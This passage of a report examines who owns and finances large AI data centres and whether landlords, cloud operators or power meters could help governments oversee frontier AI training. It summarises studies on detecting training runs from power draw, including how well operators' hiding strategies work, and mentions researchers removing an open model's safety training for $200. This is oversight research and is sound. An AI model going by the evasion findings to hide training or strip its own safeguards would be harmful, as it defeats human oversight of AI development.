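| AIP and Aligned | Aligned, owned by AIP, MGX and GIP | Probably hyperscalers, for the most part | Many tenants and their customers | $100bn, including debt | Purchase at a value of about $40bn, plus $5bn for expansion | Undisclosed part of 6.4 GW |
| Stargate, Abilene | Crusoe and partners | Oracle | OpenAI | Part of $500bn | About $31bn, by Epoch AI's estimate | 618 MW delivered; 824 MW estimated |
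| Stargate, six other US sites | Various developers, including Vantage, Stack and SB Energy | Oracle or SoftBank | OpenAI | Part of $500bn | No total disclosed | None confirmed |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Not disclosed | OpenAI | No total disclosed | $1.5bn from Nvidia for SB Energy; guarantee of up to $105bn | None; first 800 MW due in 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | G42 leads the project | Not disclosed | OpenAI and others | $30bn | Not disclosed | None confirmed; 200 MW due in 2026 |
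| El Paso | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% | Probably Meta | Meta | $14bn | $4.9bn in cash from BlackRock; $12.5bn of debt, partly overlapping | None; due from 2028 |
| Nvidia's platforms | Depends on the deal | Depends on the deal | AI developers, clouds and businesses | Over $500bn | None binding at the announcement | None |

AIP has announced much less than Stargate, but it owns a working company with paying tenants. Stargate has one large site running, which shows that the separate contracts can produce a working data center, though so far at a fraction of the original scale.

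### Shared investors and rival developers

The investors behind AIP and Stargate overlap, even though the projects include rival AI companies. OpenAI is part of Stargate, and Musk's xAI joined AIP two months after Stargate was announced. MGX co-founded AIP, was among Stargate's first equity investors, and has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also controls G42, which leads the campus in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft co-founded AIP, is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and now has the site next to OpenAI's at Abilene.

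Nvidia has the most overlapping roles. It belongs to AIP, supplies Stargate, owns part of SB Energy and guarantees OpenAI's lease in Ohio. BlackRock is also one of the six firms in Nvidia's initiative. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* quotes Larry Fink as saying that the initiative "deepens our relationship with NVIDIA, including through the AI Infrastructure Partnership".

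The partnership and Stargate are also linked through their data-center developers. MGX holds stakes in both Aligned and Vantage, and Vantage is developing Stargate sites in Texas and Wisconsin that account for 3.3 GW, about a third of the planned American total. MGX can therefore profit whether OpenAI rents from Vantage or a hyperscaler rents from Aligned. Stack is developing Stargate's New Mexico site, and AIP has been negotiating for Stack's Asia-Pacific business, though not its American one.

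Developers still compete for users, staff and chips, but their financiers do not fit neatly into rival camps. A fund with stakes in several developers and their data-center landlords gains from the growth of the whole industry and does not need any one company to win. Shared ownership does not guarantee cooperation, however, and MGX's stake in Stargate did not prevent the other partners from falling out.

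Common investors could influence which projects get money, how soon and on what terms. Those with enough votes could also steer a scarce site towards one tenant, and those with seats on two boards might see two rivals' plans. The clearest documented case is in Ohio, where Nvidia's exclusivity terms shut competing chips out of an 8 GW campus. Nvidia also has the right to take over or relet the lease if OpenAI defaults, which could let it influence who uses more than half of that capacity.

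Nothing in the public record shows that MGX, Microsoft or BlackRock has used its stakes to move compute from one developer to another, hold back a rival or affect how a developer trains its models. This is weak evidence that they have not, because the leases and shareholder agreements that would reveal it are mostly private. Nvidia, as a listed company, disclosed the cap on its Ohio guarantee in a securities filing, but MGX and Aligned are unlisted and have no comparable duty to disclose.

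## Does pooled ownership make AI easier or harder to oversee?

The purchase of Aligned made AIP, MGX and GIP landlords to companies that governments may want to oversee. A landlord could help with oversight because it controls data centers that AI companies need and does not train models itself. How much it could help depends on what it can learn about its tenants and whether anyone can require it to share that information.

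### The case for compute governance

Compute governance means using control over compute, or information about it, to oversee how companies develop and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case that later work builds on. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold.

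The argument rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because users can be denied access to chips. It is quantifiable, because outsiders can count chips and know how fast they run. Finally, a few companies dominate its supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

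Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments can use compute to see who is building powerful AI (visibility), steer chips towards some projects (allocation) and cut off those who break the rules (enforcement). Their examples range from mandatory reporting by cloud companies to a digital lock that several parties must open before a risky training run can start. They present many of these proposals as sketches and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

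They emphasize training because oversight gets harder afterwards. A copy of a finished model can run on relatively few chips, and people can share or steal it over the internet. Training a frontier model still takes a large, conspicuous site of the kind Aligned builds.

### How well the argument fits a landlord

Aligned's sites are detectable because a 2 GW campus cannot be hidden from satellites or from the utility that connects it, but seeing the building does not reveal whose chips are inside. Excluding users is harder for a landlord, which can turn away new tenants but has little control over existing ones or their customers.

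The supply chain is concentrated mostly upstream of Aligned. A rule imposed on TSMC or Nvidia would affect a large share of the world's AI chips, while one imposed on Aligned would affect only the chips in its own data centers. Developers could also use other sites, as Anthropic did when it combined five mid-sized ones.

What a landlord can quantify is power, and power only sets an upper limit on computing. Take a 100 MW hall filled at the density of OpenAI's data centres in 2025, which would hold about 92,000 H100-equivalents. Sastry and colleagues assume a peak of 990 trillion operations a second for an H100, of which a training run achieves 30%. The hall would then perform roughly:

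92,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, the hall would perform 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for a frontier model, in about 42 days. A landlord who saw the hall draw full power for six weeks would know that the tenant could have trained such a model there, but the tenant might equally have been answering chatbot queries.

### What a power meter could reveal

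In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) by measuring the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They recorded 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and a hardened detector still caught at least 99% of the training under three of them.

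A landlord cannot attach a probe to a tenant's chip, but it can meter the power entering the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether that would be enough to detect training. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second, but its timing drifts as individual chips slow down or overheat. The paper uses a method from sonar to track the drifting signal.

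Their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight hiding strategies, only an extreme version of one worked well. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this strategy also required roughly two to more than three times as much compute for the same result.

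These results come from simulated power data. The simulation gives 90% of the AI power to one main job, so the signal would be harder to detect in a building where several large tenants share one meter. The meter must also take at least two readings a second. Electricity billing typically uses averages over many minutes, which would erase the signal, so Aligned would probably need extra equipment. Other work whose power use has a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

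Even with a perfect meter, a regulator could not identify the model, the training data or the hyperscaler's customer, which are what it most wants to know. Training is also legal and routine in these buildings, so detecting it would matter mainly under a future agreement in which a company or country promised to declare its training runs or to refrain from training.

### Landlords and cloud companies as intermediaries

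The company that rents out the chips knows far more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses compute, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules.

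Heim and colleagues had in mind companies that both own and run data centres. At Aligned, two or more companies share that role, and the tenant holds most of the useful information. A cloud operator has billing records that a customer would struggle to falsify, and it also sees traffic between machines. Neither the operator nor the landlord can normally inspect a customer's code or data. As the landlord, Aligned can fill part of the security role with guards, locks and cameras, and it can keep lease and power records.

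An independent landlord might be most useful for oversight when its tenant both develops AI models and runs its own cloud. Google does both, so a regulator has no outside cloud company to question about Google DeepMind. If Google trained a model in a rented hall, the landlord would be an outside party with access to the power supply. But AIP is not a very independent landlord, because Microsoft is part of it and Aligned relies on hyperscalers. Without a legal duty, Aligned has little reason to disclose information about its tenants.

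A later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), is less optimistic about intermediaries. It concludes that oversight through them is "necessary but insufficient", partly because people can run capable open-weight models (models that anyone can download) without a large cloud company.

### Which rules reach which layer

Several rules use a compute threshold to decide which companies they cover, but they place duties on companies other than the data center's landlord.

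| Rule | Whom it binds | Layer at a site like Aligned's |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Frontier developer |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Frontier developer |
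| US chip export controls | Companies that ship or transfer controlled chips abroad | Chip supplier or chip owner |
| US customer-identification rule, proposed in 2024 | American cloud companies with foreign customers | Cloud operator |
| US foreign-investment review | Foreign buyers and the American company they invest in | Investors and site owner |

None of the AI rules in the table requires Aligned to report anything merely because it owns the building. Foreign-investment review is the only listed rule that concerns Aligned's investors as investors, and it covers who is buying, not what the tenants do with AI. Aligned must still follow ordinary laws on land, power and pollution.

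Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would close a gap in the export controls. A company that cannot buy controlled chips may be able to rent them in another country, and Sastry and colleagues list cloud access among the ways around the controls. The Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the rule had not become binding by January 2025. That month, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI, on which the proposal was partly based.

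That order also came closest to covering data centres directly. It required companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations a second, combined with fast networking. At the speed used above, that is about 100,000 H100s, which would need some 110 MW, so clusters on Aligned's larger campuses could have qualified. The tenant would probably have had to report them, since it possesses the chips.

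*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that neither the order nor the EU's law created an independent way to check the compute that developers report. A landlord's records could help, although no rule in the table requires anyone to compare them with developers' reports. If a developer declared one short training run but the landlord's records showed its halls drawing full power for months, an inspector would know to ask what else had been running.

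### Few owners, for and against

Concentration makes inspection easier. A regulator that wanted lease and power records for Aligned's 51 campuses could get them from one company. Heim and colleagues similarly point out that each cloud company serves several AI developers, and that there are far fewer cloud companies able to support frontier work than there are banks. Long leases also record who took how much capacity, where and for how long, although a hyperscaler's lease will not name the hyperscaler's customers.

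The same concentration gives owners more leverage against a regulator. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over compute "carries serious risks", including corporations using state power for their own ends. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, go further, calling the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest risk society faces. They worry that fights over individual data centres distract from it.

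Schneier and Sanders observe that opponents of data centres do best against early, speculative proposals and worst against well-funded ones. In one of their examples, local officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. If Schneier and Sanders are right, investors as large as AIP's make a project harder to stop. Still, Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects.

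The industry has also organised. OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone (unrelated to AIP's BlackRock) and Blackstone's data-centre company QTS formed the American Infrastructure Alliance with several trade unions. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance will campaign in seven states and offer to help write standards for data centres, hoping to prevent construction bans. It has reason to move quickly, because in August the governor of Texas halted approvals for new data centres and the governor of Pennsylvania tightened that state's rules. Aligned has broken ground on campuses in both states.

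Nichols names none of AIP's founders among the alliance's backers, but an older group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, has closer ties to the partnership. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) lists Microsoft, Cisco and NextEra, which all have roles in AIP, as members and reports that the coalition plans to resist closer scrutiny of the industry. Lobbying is legal and ordinary, and the alliance's campaign concerns land, electricity and jobs more than model safety. But companies that have learned to bargain with states over construction could use the same contacts to resist a reporting requirement.

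Another worry is that a power created for oversight could serve whoever holds it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a cloud company's ability to monitor and restrict customers could enforce a government's export controls or, under different management, support a pool of compute that its users govern together. The company could also use this ability to serve its own interests. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* recounts that Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf from its Claude models in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic withheld a model, not compute, but a cloud company with a rival among its customers would face a similar temptation.

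As a partial remedy, Sastry and colleagues suggest letting the law decide who loses access, with the cloud company only carrying out the decision. They worried mainly about the opposite problem, that revenue would tempt a company to keep serving a customer it should cut off. That seems the likelier failure for Aligned, which has a few very large tenants and debts to service.

### Does outside money widen access?

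Investors can reply that funds like AIP reduce concentration, because without outside capital only companies able to pay for their own data centres could have them. Lake Mariner partly supports this, since outside lenders and landlords are helping Anthropic get capacity without building it.

New capital may, however, relieve a shortage of buildings while leaving the same companies in charge of the computing. Lenders want tenants with strong credit, and a university or a young company can rarely sign a ten-year lease for 100 MW. Aligned's dependence on hyperscalers suggests that most of its new space will go to companies that already have a lot of it. A smaller developer would then have to rent chips from one of them. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from an address by Tom Wheeler, warns that three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud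 computing. They can use preferential access, bundling and long contracts to influence which start-ups grow.

AIP's promise of open access could prevent this, but an outsider probably could not enforce it. The partners made the promise in a press release, and its terms are so vague that a court would struggle to treat it as a contract. A rejected tenant might have a claim under competition law if the owners had abused a dominant position, but that claim would not depend on the promise. The promise would be easier to enforce if the partners wrote it into Aligned's leasing rules, or if a government made it a condition of a permit. Wheeler's model is the open internet, where innovators could rely on non-discriminatory access to shared standards.

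### The state investors

MGX, the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek are each backed by a foreign government, which raises a separate issue. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review foreign purchases that affect national security. It can demand changes, and the president can block a deal. The buyers disclosed that the purchase of Aligned needed regulatory approval, but the law keeps CFIUS filings confidential. It is not public whether the committee reviewed MGX's stake or, if it did, what it asked for.

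CFIUS considers an investor's rights as well as the size of its stake. A foreign investor that gains control of an American business can face review whatever the business does. In sensitive businesses, a minority stake can also trigger review if it gives the investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. A passive investor has none of these rights. It collects its share of the profits but cannot choose tenants, send staff into a data hall or order a shutdown.

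Kuwait's fund and Temasek may well be passive investors, since the partners describe them only as anchor investors, but the terms are private. MGX does not look passive, because it has a leading role in AIP and a direct stake in Aligned. It could plausibly influence where Aligned builds and which tenants get priority, unless its agreements rule that out.

Even an active owner could not access a tenant's models through a board seat, though it might learn about the tenant's expansion plans, the layout of its data halls and how much power it draws. An owner with physical access could also spy on a tenant with the same metering methods a regulator would use to inspect one. There is no public evidence that MGX has sought such access, and an American site stays under American law whoever owns it.

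Passive investors also have some influence, because they can decline to invest again. AIP had raised well under half of its equity target by January 2026, so its managers had good reason to keep large state funds happy. Pressure from these funds could affect which countries and projects get money, but it would be a slow and clumsy way to influence a particular AI model.

### Is compute a weakening proxy?

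All of this assumes that controlling large amounts of compute still means controlling powerful AI. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at about five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, work that costs $100 today would cost between about 60 cents and $4 in two years.

These are the costs of running models, but training a model to a given level also gets cheaper as algorithms and chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip at the end of 2025 trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that gap holds, control over large data centres delays the spread of any one ability by perhaps a year. Some dangerous abilities may never have needed a large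 data centre. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can and took less than 10²³ operations to train. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models with a single chip and $200.

Frontier developers, however, use the savings to build better models. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. New abilities still require an enormous data centre even as older ones become cheap, so a regulator can keep some control over new models after losing it over old ones. Sastry and colleagues expected this in 2024, provided that larger training runs kept producing better models and developers could not easily split a run across many small sites.

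Schneier and Sanders think demand for centralised computing may decline as models shrink and people run them on their own devices, leaving a glut like the one in fibre-optic cable in the early 2000s. No such decline is visible yet in the spending figures. If it happened, the buildings AIP's investors own would be less valuable and less useful to a regulator.

Fixed thresholds will become outdated in any case. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit computing speed of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold. A regulator that counted only chips or megawatts would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.
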